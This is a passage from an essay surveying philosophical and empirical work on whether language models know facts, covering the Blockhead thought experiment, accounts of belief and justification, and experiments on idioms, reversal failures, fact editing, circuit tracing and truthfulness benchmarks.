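In Millière and Buckner's version, a large, clever and well-funded team works out in advance the best reply to anything a questioner might type. The machine, now known as Blockhead, looks up the question in its memory and prints the stored reply. If someone asks which country lies south of Rwanda, it prints "Burundi", and it does just as well if the question is in French or comes an hour into a conversation about something else. It behaves exactly like an intelligent adult, but philosophers generally agree that it isn't intelligent, and few people would say it knows where Burundi is.

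Blockhead can also be described in two compatible ways, as retrieving stored strings and as answering questions about Africa. If two compatible descriptions were enough for knowledge, Blockhead would know geography. It would even pass every test with new wordings, because the team has thought of all of them.

Saying that Blockhead "just looks up the reply" seems to show that it knows nothing, while saying that a language model "just predicts the next word" leaves the question open. Marr's levels suggest why. Looking up the reply is Blockhead's procedure, and once we know that, crediting the machine with knowledge explains nothing more, because the team's knowledge explains the answers. Goddu and colleagues' view that the people who make and use a tool have the knowledge is entirely convincing here. "It predicts the next word" doesn't describe a procedure, so we would have to find out what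 procedure the model uses before we could decide whether it knows anything.

A language model can't literally be a Blockhead, because a table of every possible text would be far too large, as Schüle's figures suggest. Millière and Buckner add that models memorise some passages word for word, but that they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

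But there are many possibilities between a lookup table and a mind. A more careful sceptic thinks that models fill in answers between the examples they have memorised, and do badly on questions too unlike any of them. In 2024 Millière and Buckner proposed treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis. Researchers would start by assuming that a model only retrieves stored answers, and drop that assumption when the evidence rules it out. Scientists who study animal behaviour do something similar when they first try to explain what an animal does by reflexes or simple conditioning. For language models, the evidence has to include experiments on what the network stores and how it uses what it stores, because good answers alone would never distinguish the model from Blockhead.

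Cappelen and Dever think the experience of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users counts for far more than a few theorists' reactions to an odd story about an imaginary machine. This may be a fair complaint when someone presents such a story as a description of ChatGPT. But Block's machine is a counterexample to the general claim that anything that answers well enough must have a mind, and one imaginary case can refute such a claim.

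### Truth as an aim

Cappelen and Dever's own case begins with the ordinary observation that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that answering a question involves understanding it, having beliefs about the subject and intending to reply, so ChatGPT must do all three, and that the obvious explanation of its success is that it knows a lot. They then invite sceptics to name something that knowledge requires and ChatGPT lacks. Blockhead would also seem to answer questions, so their case depends heavily on how well they deal with the sceptics' suggestions.

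Cappelen and Dever reject the argument that ChatGPT doesn't aim at truth because training only makes it produce likely sequences of words. They reply that things can get aims in more than one way. Hearts have the aim of circulating blood because of evolution, and a juicer has the aim of extracting juice because its designers intended it. Neither model fits a trained network very well, so they propose that it gets its aims from its development. During training, parameter settings that score well persist and those that score badly gradually disappear, much as in natural selection. They are scored on text written by millions of people who mostly meant to say something true. The resulting network therefore produces mostly true text, and Cappelen and Dever conclude that its states aim to track the truth.

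The comparison with hearts can also count against the view. Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but biologists say they are for pumping, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Training on text favours networks that match the text. A true continuation often matches it best, but where the text repeats the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains, a network scores better by repeating it too. Truth then looks more like a by-product, like the thumping, than what the networks are for. Post-training may be a better source of the aim of saying true things, at least when raters reward accuracy.

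Cappelen and Dever consider a related objection from the philosopher Emma Borg, who says that chatbots produce plausible falsehoods alongside truths and fabricate evidence for the falsehoods, so the norm for their output is plausibility, not truth. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are also biased and talk a lot of nonsense, yet we still think that people aim at truth. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from ChatGPT's mistakes, but it doesn't answer the objection about the heart, which concerns what the training favoured and would apply even to a network that never made a mistake.

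They also quote ChatGPT's statement that it always aims to give accurate and truthful answers. This is poor evidence, because post-training could easily lead a chatbot to produce that sentence whether or not it was true.

### Evidence and justification

Another suggestion is that ChatGPT can't have justified beliefs, because it has no senses and therefore no evidence. Cappelen and Dever first reply that it can give reasons. When they asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, ChatGPT mentioned the band's raw sound, its lyrics and the groups it inspired. They think this looks like a proper justification.

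They find it harder to say what evidence ChatGPT has that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. They reject the obvious answer, that its training text told it so, because the network doesn't understand English at the start of training and so can't be told anything in English. They add that the network ends up knowing things the text didn't contain, and rejecting some of what it did contain. Their own answer avoids the problem with testimony, that a child can't learn from a teacher she doesn't understand.

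Cappelen and Dever instead propose a toy model called "Saying-to-Believing". In this model, ChatGPT believes something because it is disposed to say it, and this disposition is also its evidence. They compare the disposition to a speaker's sense of grammar, which she acquired through long exposure to English. If "a red little book" sounds wrong to her, that is evidence that it is wrong. Cappelen and Dever ask why ChatGPT's dispositions, which also came from long exposure, couldn't be evidence too. They even suggest that these dispositions may be a kind of perception, with which ChatGPT "looks" to see what the capital of Mongolia is. They admit that the dispositions may be evidence only in an extended sense.

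The comparison with grammar is less helpful than it seems. English speakers' sense of what sounds right is an excellent guide to grammar because it largely determines what is correct in English, but it doesn't determine where Burundi is. As Stoljar and Zhang argue, a trained sense of which words sound right would be evidence about what people write. Perception is a better comparison, because our eyes don't determine what colour a car is but are still a good source of evidence, since they are usually accurate. On that reading, ChatGPT's dispositions would justify its beliefs on subjects where training made those dispositions accurate, but not where it taught ChatGPT a myth. This view is close to reliabilism, and one could defend it without claiming that ChatGPT sees anything.

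Saying-to-Believing also makes belief and justification too easy to have. If a disposition to say something is both the belief and the evidence for it, then every belief formed this way has evidence, and requiring justification rules nothing out. Blockhead, too, is disposed to say that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Cappelen and Dever could answer that Blockhead didn't acquire its disposition through training, but then they would be relying on how a system comes to give its answers, not just on the fact that it gives them.

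### What would count as a belief

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious. They look at research on the inner workings of language models and, according to Millière and Buckner, find strong reasons to think that models have internal states that represent things. On the usual philosophical account, a state of the network represents that Burundi is south of Rwanda only if it reliably carries that information and the network uses it to produce its answers. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong, as it might be if the network were trained on a bad atlas.

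Goldstein and Levinstein think it debatable whether such states are full beliefs. In ordinary psychology, beliefs combine with desires to produce action, and they stay fairly stable. If Alice believes that it's raining and wants to stay dry, she takes an umbrella, and rewording a question about the weather doesn't change her belief. A model's answers can change with the prompt, which is a reason to doubt that they come from one stable belief.

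*Deflating Deflationism* suggests a way to credit models with something less than full human belief. It uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, on which believing something means having an internal state with that content and the right kind of causal role. Human belief may involve more than this, such as self-awareness or emotion, but a system that met Fodor's conditions would have what the paper calls an "F-belief", a simpler state that is still mental. This approach risks settling the question by definition, since anyone can invent a weak sense of "belief" and then find beliefs everywhere. The paper replies that Fodor's conditions pick out a real kind of state and aren't an arbitrary list. The conditions do at least seem to exclude a table that stores a separate reply for every conversation. Such a table seems to contain no single state with the content that Burundi is south of Rwanda,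 because nothing connects the thousands of entries that mention it.

### Five definitions of knowledge

*Defining Knowledge* translates five philosophical accounts of knowledge into requirements for a language model. Four of them require the model to believe a proposition in order to know it, and believing here means giving the proposition high confidence compared with the alternatives.

| Account of knowledge | What the model needs, besides the proposition's being true | Could a model meet it? |
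|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | To believe it, to believe everything that follows from it, and to believe nothing that conflicts with it | Not strictly, but nor could a person |
| Justified true belief | To believe it, with some available account of why | Yes on a loose reading of "account", but doubtful on a strict one |
| Knowledge as basic, not built from belief and justification | To have it in a "knowledge bank" | Unclear, since nobody has found a distinct one in an ordinary model |
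| Intellectual virtue | To believe it purely because of an aim at truth | Only if models can have such an aim |
| True belief that leads to correct predictions | To believe it and, in most cases, the relevant truths that follow from it | Yes, at least for some facts |

The demand for coherence is far too strong if taken literally. It would require anyone who accepts the axioms of geometry to believe every theorem. If Bob believed that eighty-four is prime, he would know nothing at all, because in ordinary logic an impossible claim implies everything, including that Burundi is not south of Rwanda. People also fail to apply what they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many reply "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. A model that makes this kind of mistake may still have the knowledge.

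The account based on correct predictions avoids this by requiring a model to get only most of the relevant consequences right. The paper's example is a footballer who changes clubs. If engineers edit a model so that it names his new club, its answers about his league and country of residence should usually change too. Checking these related answers is a much better test than asking for one sentence. Many researchers have credited models with knowing a fact after a single fill-in-the-blank question, but a model might complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and give "Hamburg" when the wording changes.

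*Defining Knowledge* accepts several possible sources of justification, including a printed chain of reasoning, citations, and methods that trace an answer to the training text. These aren't all justification in the same sense. An engineer who traces "Burundi" to an encyclopedia has a reason to trust the answer, but it doesn't follow that the model has one. Printed reasoning may not help either. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that its logical validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. The reasons that ChatGPT gave about the Velvet Underground may therefore not be what produced its answer. A reliabilist could ignore those reasons and check how often the model is right.

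The account based on intellectual virtue doesn't count lucky success as knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* borrows the story of a conscientious judge who convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Somebody has secretly swapped the prisoner for the real killer, so the right man goes to prison, but not because of the judge's good work. It is hard to say what intellectual virtue would be in a model, but some researchers have made a start by discarding answers that a model still gets right when they remove a crucial part of the question. If a model prints "Burundi" after "The country to the south of … is", with "Rwanda" missing, its correct answer to the full question may have been a guess.

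The paper's definition of belief also leaves room for Shanahan's original objection, because a model's high confidence may be only about the next word. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, two of Grzankowski's co-authors on *Deflating Deflationism*, raise the same difficulty elsewhere. According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street call it a "bridging problem", because something has to connect the probability of some tokens to a degree of belief in a proposition.

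If high confidence in an output were enough for belief, Blockhead would meet the definition based on correct predictions better than any language model does, since its table also has the right answer to every related question. So anyone who denies that Blockhead knows where Burundi is must hold either that belief requires more than confident output or that knowledge requires more than true belief with correct consequences. Either way, they can't decide whether a language model knows where Burundi is without finding out how the network gets from "Rwanda" to "Burundi".

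## Does a model store the fact or only the wording?

Someone who can recite "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" has learned a particular string of words. If she says "small" instead of "little", she has got it wrong, and a French version is a different poem. Knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda shouldn't depend on the exact words. Bob can rephrase the fact, or say it in French if he speaks French. He can infer that Rwanda is north of Burundi. He can also combine the fact with other things he knows to work out that someone driving south out of Rwanda will soon need Burundian francs.

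Researchers have run all four tests (rewording, translation, reversal and inference) on language models. Because Block's machine would pass them all, many of the experiments also examine what happens inside the network. The best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now old, but work from 2025 and 2026 has revisited many of the same questions.

### How a model finishes an idiom

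The laboratory work closest to the nursery rhyme is *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, in which Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied how models finish phrases such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". They wanted phrases that a model could finish only from memory, so the last word had to be the only right one wherever the phrase occurred, and it had to depend on the whole phrase. "Crying over spilt" qualifies because anyone who didn't know the idiom might expect "wine" or "juice", but "It's raining cats and" fails because a model could guess "dogs" from "cats" alone. "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" might have failed for the same reason, since "twinkle" already suggests "star".

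This left 814 English idioms. The larger of two versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, finished 48 per cent of them correctly.

A network of this kind processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's result becomes a prediction. Haviv and colleagues also converted each earlier layer's result into a prediction, to see which word the model would have ranked highest if it had stopped there. When a model completed an idiom correctly, the right word rose to the top of the ranking in the early layers, while its probability was still close to zero. Its probability then climbed steeply in the later layers, to above 0.6 on average. For ordinary phrases from Wikipedia, the two stages were much harder to tell apart, and the predicted word's probability ended at about 0.2. Switching off parts of the early layers often stopped GPT-2 from completing the idiom, but switching off parts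 of the later layers rarely did, which suggests that the model retrieved the word early.

They then did the same with facts, using 17,855 statements such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French". The smaller GPT-2 completed only 786 of them correctly, and those showed the same two stages as the idioms. So in GPT-2, recalling a fact looked much like completing an idiom.

That helps the sceptic only a little. The two stages show when the network finds the word, but not what it needs to find it. It needs the exact words to complete an idiom, but might not need them to recall a fact. Haviv and colleagues point out that one can state the same fact in many ways, which is why facts don't meet their two conditions. Bob may also take about as long to finish a proverb as to name a capital.

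An idiom also differs from "Twinkle, twinkle" because it has a meaning that one can know separately from its words. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) tested models' understanding of idioms and found that they did better on those they had memorised. But the advantage was smaller for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, and DeepSeek-v3 was often right about Chinese idioms it hadn't memorised.

### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

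It is hard to tell whether a model trained on the internet learned a fact from an encyclopedia or just saw the question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography had six sentences, with one detail in each. One of the people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people, so that they learned what a question was, and tested them on questions about the other half.

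In the simplest version, each person had one biography and the details always came in the same order. The model learned to continue these biographies almost perfectly, getting the first token of details such as a birthplace or an employer right more than 99 per cent of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about people in the other half. Much of that came from birth dates, where it scored 33 per cent, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, had the same problem.

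Allen-Zhu and Li then used five biographies of each person, with the same details in different words and the sentences shuffled. Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent. It was only 41 per cent when they reworded the sentences without shuffling them, and 70 per cent when they shuffled the same six sentences five times without rewording them.

To find out why, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a person's details from the network's internal state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the probe could hardly ever identify the employer until the token just before the employer's name. The network seemed to predict "Meta" from earlier details in the biography, such as the birth date of 2 October 1996 and the time at MIT, so it couldn't answer a question that gave only Anya's name. With five shuffled biographies per person, the probe could identify the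 employer almost every time as soon as the person's name had appeared.

This illustrates Shanahan's contrast much better than the nursery rhyme does, because there was a fact to know. The first model could recite sentences that stated where Anya worked and still not say where she worked. The second model was the same kind of network and was also trained to predict the next token, but on different text. So the task doesn't determine whether a model can only recite a fact or can also use it.

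Burundi's location appears in print in many different wordings, so on this evidence a commercial model probably has it in the usable form. Someone who appears on a single web page may be more like Anya in the first version, though other people's biographies can help. When Allen-Zhu and Li reworded the biographies of only some people, the model also got better at answering questions about everyone else. When the training text had one biography per person but included questions about half the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the rest.

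### One-way facts

Anyone who reads that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often couldn't. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on a small set of new texts about invented celebrities like Barrington, with 30 wordings of each fact. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others. The researchers then tested the model with questions whose wordings hadn't appeared in training.

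| Order in the training text | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

The model failed the reversed questions. Given Barrington's description, it assigned her name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Other sizes of GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-1 did no better. Including other celebrities in the training set, with their facts in both orders, didn't help.

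Berglund and colleagues also tested models on facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a well-known celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Tom Cruise when asked who her son was. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4's training text contained, and post-training may have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals. But versions of Llama-1 without any post-training had a similar gap.

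The table shows that GPT-3 had stored more than a wording, though a sceptic might disagree because anyone who knew what Pfeiffer's son was called could answer both questions in the pair. GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time in answer to questions phrased in new ways, which reciting a rhyme doesn't allow. It had a one-way link from a description to a name, which is more than a string of words but less than we would expect of someone who had grasped that Barrington and the director were the same person.

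People have one-way links too. A learner of French may understand "hérisson" when she reads it, but be unable to think of the word when she sees a hedgehog. We would still say she knew what it meant. But she would at least recognise the word if someone offered it. GPT-3 didn't favour the right name over a random one, so it seems to have had nothing to recall, rather than trouble recalling it.

GPT-4 had no difficulty inferring that B is A when the prompt included the fact that A is B. So the problem lies in what training stores, and it matters less for a system that can look the fact up first. It may also matter less for a chatbot that writes out what it remembers before answering, but only if Pfeiffer's name leads it to recall Cruise.

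Reversing a fact also takes more than swapping the names. A model that swapped the two sides of every sentence would turn "Burundi is south of Rwanda" into a false statement and "Burundi is a country" into the unnatural "A country is Burundi". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point and counts only proper inverses, such as "north of" for "south of".

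### Attempts to lift the curse

Early remedies gave models practice in the missing direction. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that GLM, a family of models with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. This helped a lot on reversed questions. But if a model has to be trained on every fact in both directions, a sceptic can say that it has learned two word patterns instead of one.

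A model that learned the reverse of a fact without ever seeing it would be a stronger answer to the sceptic. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) partly achieve this in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, and offer an explanation of why models normally don't learn the reverse.

They begin with a very simple network. What it learns is like a table with a column for each name in a question and a row for each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the entry in Bob's column and Alice's row, which the training doesn't raise above the entries for other women, so the network gives every woman the same score.

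Ma and colleagues then add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about who married whom, but they change which table the training arrives at. Training of this kind tends towards tables with a low nuclear norm, which is a measure of size that favours tables whose rows resemble one another. Here is a toy version with one couple, in which the columns stand for Alice and Bob in the question, the rows stand for Alice and Bob as answers, and $x$ is the missing link from Bob to Alice:

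$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|M\|_* = \sqrt{5 - 2x + x^2} \quad \text{for } 0 \le x \le 1$$

The 1 at the bottom left comes from "Alice's husband is Bob", and the two on the diagonal come from the added sentences. The norm is about 2.24 if $x$ is 0 and 2 if $x$ is 1, so the simplest table that fits the training text also contains the reverse link. Without the added sentences, the diagonal entries can be zero, and the norm is lowest when $x$ is 0.

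Ma and colleagues got weaker results with a real language model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama that they fine-tuned on 100 invented couples. When they trained it only on who was whose husband, it got almost none of the reversed questions right. It still failed when they added "The name of Alice is Alice". It answered about half correctly only when they rephrased that sentence as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated the original facts several times. It could also learn a bad shortcut and answer that Bob's wife was Bob.

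The length of the names also mattered. The model got nearly every reversal right when the "names" were numbers of one token each, and about 10 per cent right when each name took three tokens. This suggests that the model wasn't just learning who was married to whom, because a marriage doesn't depend on how software splits the couple's names into tokens.

Even when a model answers in both directions, it may not have a single fact behind both answers. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, so the models sometimes had to predict the earlier name from the later one. When tested on invented celebrities, BERT, an older Google model designed for filling gaps, answered 86 per cent of reversed questions correctly, and Gemma 3, a newer model with four billion parameters, answered 45 per cent. Both scored zero if the training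 never hid the earlier name.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the network's internal states when it recalled a fact and when it recalled the reverse. If both came from one stored fact, the two states should be close together, or at least differ in the same way from one fact to the next. The researchers found neither pattern. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the change in state between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. The models seem to have stored each direction separately, although the classifier could detect only fairly simple regularities and might have missed a more complicated one.

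Diffusion language models, which can fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, tend to do better at reversal. They still show the reversal curse to some extent, and *DiffER* (2026) proposes a remedy. The language models in Ma and Coda-Forno's experiments were far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so their percentages don't predict how often a current chatbot would fail. But the experiments do show that researchers haven't yet found a training method that reliably turns a sentence about two things into a fact the model can recall starting from either one.

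### Changing a fact inside the network

If a model has stored a fact rather than a set of sentences, changing the fact in one place should change every sentence the model produces about it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. A GPT model reliably continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". They traced this answer largely to certain parts of the middle layers when the model processes the subject's name, and then edited the parameters there.

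Their method treats part of a layer as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key is a string of numbers $k$ that stands for the Space Needle, and the value is another string that leads to "Seattle". The layer computes the value by multiplying the key by a table of parameters $W$. To make the same key return a new value $v$, say one that leads to "Paris", it is enough to add a correction:

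$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying the new table by $k$ gives exactly $v$. A key that has nothing in common with $k$ returns the same value as before. This is the simplest formula that works. Meng and colleagues' method also accounts for the layer's other keys, so that their values change as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues found that when they edited a fact in a model, the change carried over to other wordings of the fact but not to other subjects. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model has only memorised sentences, because changing one memorised sentence would not change its paraphrases. They called the edited facts "factual associations", a term that Shanahan commends because it describes a mechanism without implying that the model believes anything.

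The term may also be more accurate. Every wording of the question contains the name "Space Needle", so the edit might only have attached "Paris" to that name, without changing any internal representation of where the tower is. One way to find out is to check whether the model also gets the consequences of the edit right, as in the example of the footballer who changes clubs. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built tests for such consequences and found that the leading editing methods often failed to produce them. The problem has persisted since then, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) is one of the more recent attempts to address it.

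It isn't clear whether the failures come from the model or from the way it was edited. The model may store "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The Space Needle is in the United States" as separate items, so that changing one leaves the other alone. People also store related facts separately. Bob doesn't work out that Rwanda is in Africa each time someone mentions it. But if a trustworthy friend told Bob that the Space Needle had moved to Paris, he would revise his related beliefs as the need arose. Editing a model's parameters is more like performing surgery on it than telling it something, and we don't know how similar surgery on one of Bob's beliefs would affect the others.

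A successful edit also doesn't prove that the researchers found where the model stores the fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied the same method to a different network design, mentions earlier findings that editing doesn't always work best where a fact seems to be located.

### From Dallas to Austin

Better evidence about inference comes from watching a model combine two facts on its own. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, as it worked out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step in which the network represented Texas, although the word "Texas" didn't appear in the question. The model could have reached the answer without this step, since plenty of texts mention Dallas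 and Austin together.

The researchers could change this step as well as observe it, so they could test whether the network uses it. If the network gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" through Texas, replacing Texas with California should produce "Sacramento". A direct link between the words "Dallas" and "Austin" would give no reason to expect that result.

Texas is associated with Houston and cowboys as well as Austin, so the network has to use the word "capital" to get from Texas to Austin. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that this is still association, since Dallas is associated with Texas and Texas with Austin, but association that depends on "capital" in this way does much of what an inference does.

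Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model uses a mixture of machinery specific to one language and more abstract machinery common to several. Willison (2025), a software developer who summarised the work on his blog, highlighted the finding that the same prompt in English, French and Chinese used similar circuits. Something in the network therefore seems to correspond, at least roughly, to what sentences in different languages have in common. The model doesn't seem to have learned each language's sentences about a fact quite separately, as someone might memorise one song in three languages without understanding any of them. But this research examined particular examples in one model, so we don't know how much of what the model has learned is shared between languages in this way.

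Models can also fail at inference when they have learned two facts from separate texts and have to combine them without writing anything down. This failure is common enough to have a name, the "two-hop curse", and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) aims to fix it. Dallas and Texas appear together in many texts, so Claude's success with them doesn't mean that it would do as well with two facts about an obscure village.

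Training can sometimes even give a model a fact that no document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that language models can infer a hidden structure from scattered pieces of training data and then put it into words. Suppose no text said where Burundi was, but thousands gave driving times from Burundian towns to places in Rwanda and Tanzania. A model that could then write that Burundi was south of Rwanda wouldn't be repeating a sentence from its training data, because none would state this.

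Such inferences aren't always correct. Ma and colleagues describe a standard test in which a model learns that one man lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that a second man, Mike, also lives in Japan. The model passes if it concludes that Mike speaks Japanese. That is a reasonable guess, but many people who live in Japan don't speak Japanese. The tendency that lets a model go beyond its texts can also lead it to make false statements.

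### Where recall of facts falls

Most of these experiments cover one fact or one kind of fact at a time. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked across a whole network for a difference between reciting and reasoning. They worked mainly with a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model.

Their method relies on curvature, which is how sharply the training penalty bends upwards when the parameters shift slightly in a given direction. Averaged over a lot of text, curvature is high in directions that many passages depend on and low in directions that the network needs for only one memorised passage, because shifting the parameters in those directions affects almost no other text. Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens, removed the low-curvature directions from parts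 of three layers, and tested what the model could still do.

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering factual questions with a relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Recall of facts falls between reasoning and recitation, and by these numbers it is much closer to reasoning. But Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by looking for an edit that suppressed recitation while leaving the model coherent. That is partly why the bottom row is low, so the order of the rows is more informative than the gaps between them.

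The edit's effect also varied with the kind of fact. Accuracy on a country's largest city changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. In general, the edit reduced accuracy least for the kinds of facts that are common in text. This fits what Allen-Zhu and Li found with their biographies, since common facts also tend to appear in more wordings.

Low curvature doesn't show that the model stored the chief executives' names as bare wordings. A direction has low curvature because the network seldom uses it, and a model seldom uses the name of a small company's chief executive, however that name is stored. Even a perfect internal map of Burundi would help only with the few texts that mention Burundi. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they removed could contain precise and sophisticated mechanisms rather than memorised text.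 Removing them damaged arithmetic, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

"Paris is the capital of France" has to be memorised, like a rhyme, because nobody could work it out from general principles. But someone who has memorised it can put it in other words, as she could with a rule of arithmetic. So it isn't surprising that facts end up between rhymes and arithmetic.

### A matter of degree

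The difference between having a fact and having only its wording shows both in a model's answers and in its internal states, but few cases fall neatly on one side. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models answered 10, 41, 70 or 97 per cent of the questions, depending on how varied the text was, and there is no obvious point at which recitation stops and knowledge begins. GPT-3 could handle the fact about Barrington's film when it was reworded but not when it was reversed. The question is best asked about one fact at a time, because a single model may store Burundi's location in a form that passes all four tests and the name of an obscure company's chief executive in a form that passes none.

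Someone who has stored only the wording can still know the fact. Many English speakers have to run through "Thirty days hath September, April, June and November" to say how many days there are in April. They arguably still know that April has thirty days, because they can recite the line, understand it and take the answer from it. Allen-Zhu and Li's first model had stored sentences about Anya's employer but couldn't take the answer from them. A larger system that could recite the biography and then read it might have been able to.

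These experiments make it hard to maintain that a language model can learn only which word follows which phrase. A link isn't tied to any particular phrase if it survives rewording, works in several languages and can serve as a step towards a further answer. Shanahan can accept this, since he has always allowed that models encode knowledge. Stoljar and Zhang can still say that the link joins one set of words to another, and that nothing in the experiments connects either set to a country.

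The four tests also can't show whether what a model has stored is true. A model that had thoroughly absorbed the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains could pass all four.

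## Does anything inside a model separate the true from the likely?

A model presumably needs something inside it that responds to the difference between facts and popular claims if it is to know the facts. Shanahan denied that a bare model could have this, writing that its internal mechanisms, "whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the word sequences it predicts.

Shanahan was answering the objection that training might produce mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, if those are the best way to predict text. The objection rests on the mathematical result that neural networks can approximate any computable function. Shanahan didn't dispute that result, but replied that a bare model makes no judgements and only models which words are likely to follow which.

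### Two ways to read the claim

Shanahan may have been making a point about concepts, that being sensitive to truth means being able to use the words "true" and "false" in certain ways, such as to check a claim, argue about it and take it back. He says just before this that the model has no notion of truth because it lacks the means to use the notion as people do. On this reading, a trained network on its own isn't sensitive to truth because it can't check anything, and no discovery about its internal states could change that. The words "whatever they are" fit this reading, because nobody could rule out every possible mechanism by experiment.

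A smoke alarm can be sensitive to smoke without having any notion of smoke. In the same sense, a network is sensitive to truth if some internal state reliably differs between true and false sentences, and the difference doesn't merely reflect likelihood, topic or grammar. Researchers have spent several years testing whether any network has such a state.

The two readings are easy to confuse. The conceptual claim is nearly impossible to refute, but we can't use it to predict what a program will do. It could hold even if a network sorted true sentences from false ones perfectly, because under that claim such sorting wouldn't count as sensitivity. Someone who expects chatbots to go wrong because they "have no notion of truth" needs the empirical claim, which could be false.

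The comparison with the alarm isn't perfect, because an alarm responds to smoke that is there now, while a network's parameters stay the same whatever happens in Burundi. The experiments test whether a network separates true sentences from false ones, which is a narrower question than whether text alone can connect a network to the world.

### When the likely word is the false one

Suppose a pamphlet argues that the Earth is flat, and a network has to predict what follows "Photographs from space show a round Earth because". The author probably wrote next that the photographs were fake. In training, a network that gave a high probability to the correct explanation would get a larger penalty than one that predicted the author's claim. Even a perfect predictor would therefore sometimes continue a text with falsehoods.

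Models can repeat common misconceptions even without a misleading context. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested them on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular false belief. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, as one would expect if they were better at imitating what people write. The test was a little unfair to GPT-3, because the researchers had looked for questions it got wrong when they wrote much of the test, but larger models generally did worse in other families too.

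That pattern didn't last. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, before post-training, GPT-4 was only slightly more truthful on these questions than its predecessor, and that post-training improved it a good deal. Later chatbots have done better still, but their scores are hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been online since 2021.

We also can't judge whether a sentence is true from its probability, because too many other things affect that probability. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, gave eight models sets of sentences that differed only at the end. In one set, John was craving a glass of "cold water", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". Endings like "cold laptops", which are grammatical but nonsensical, were consistently less probable than ungrammatical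 ones like "water cold", so probability was not a good guide to grammar. Similarly, a sentence may be improbable because it is false, or because it states a fact about a village that few people have written about.

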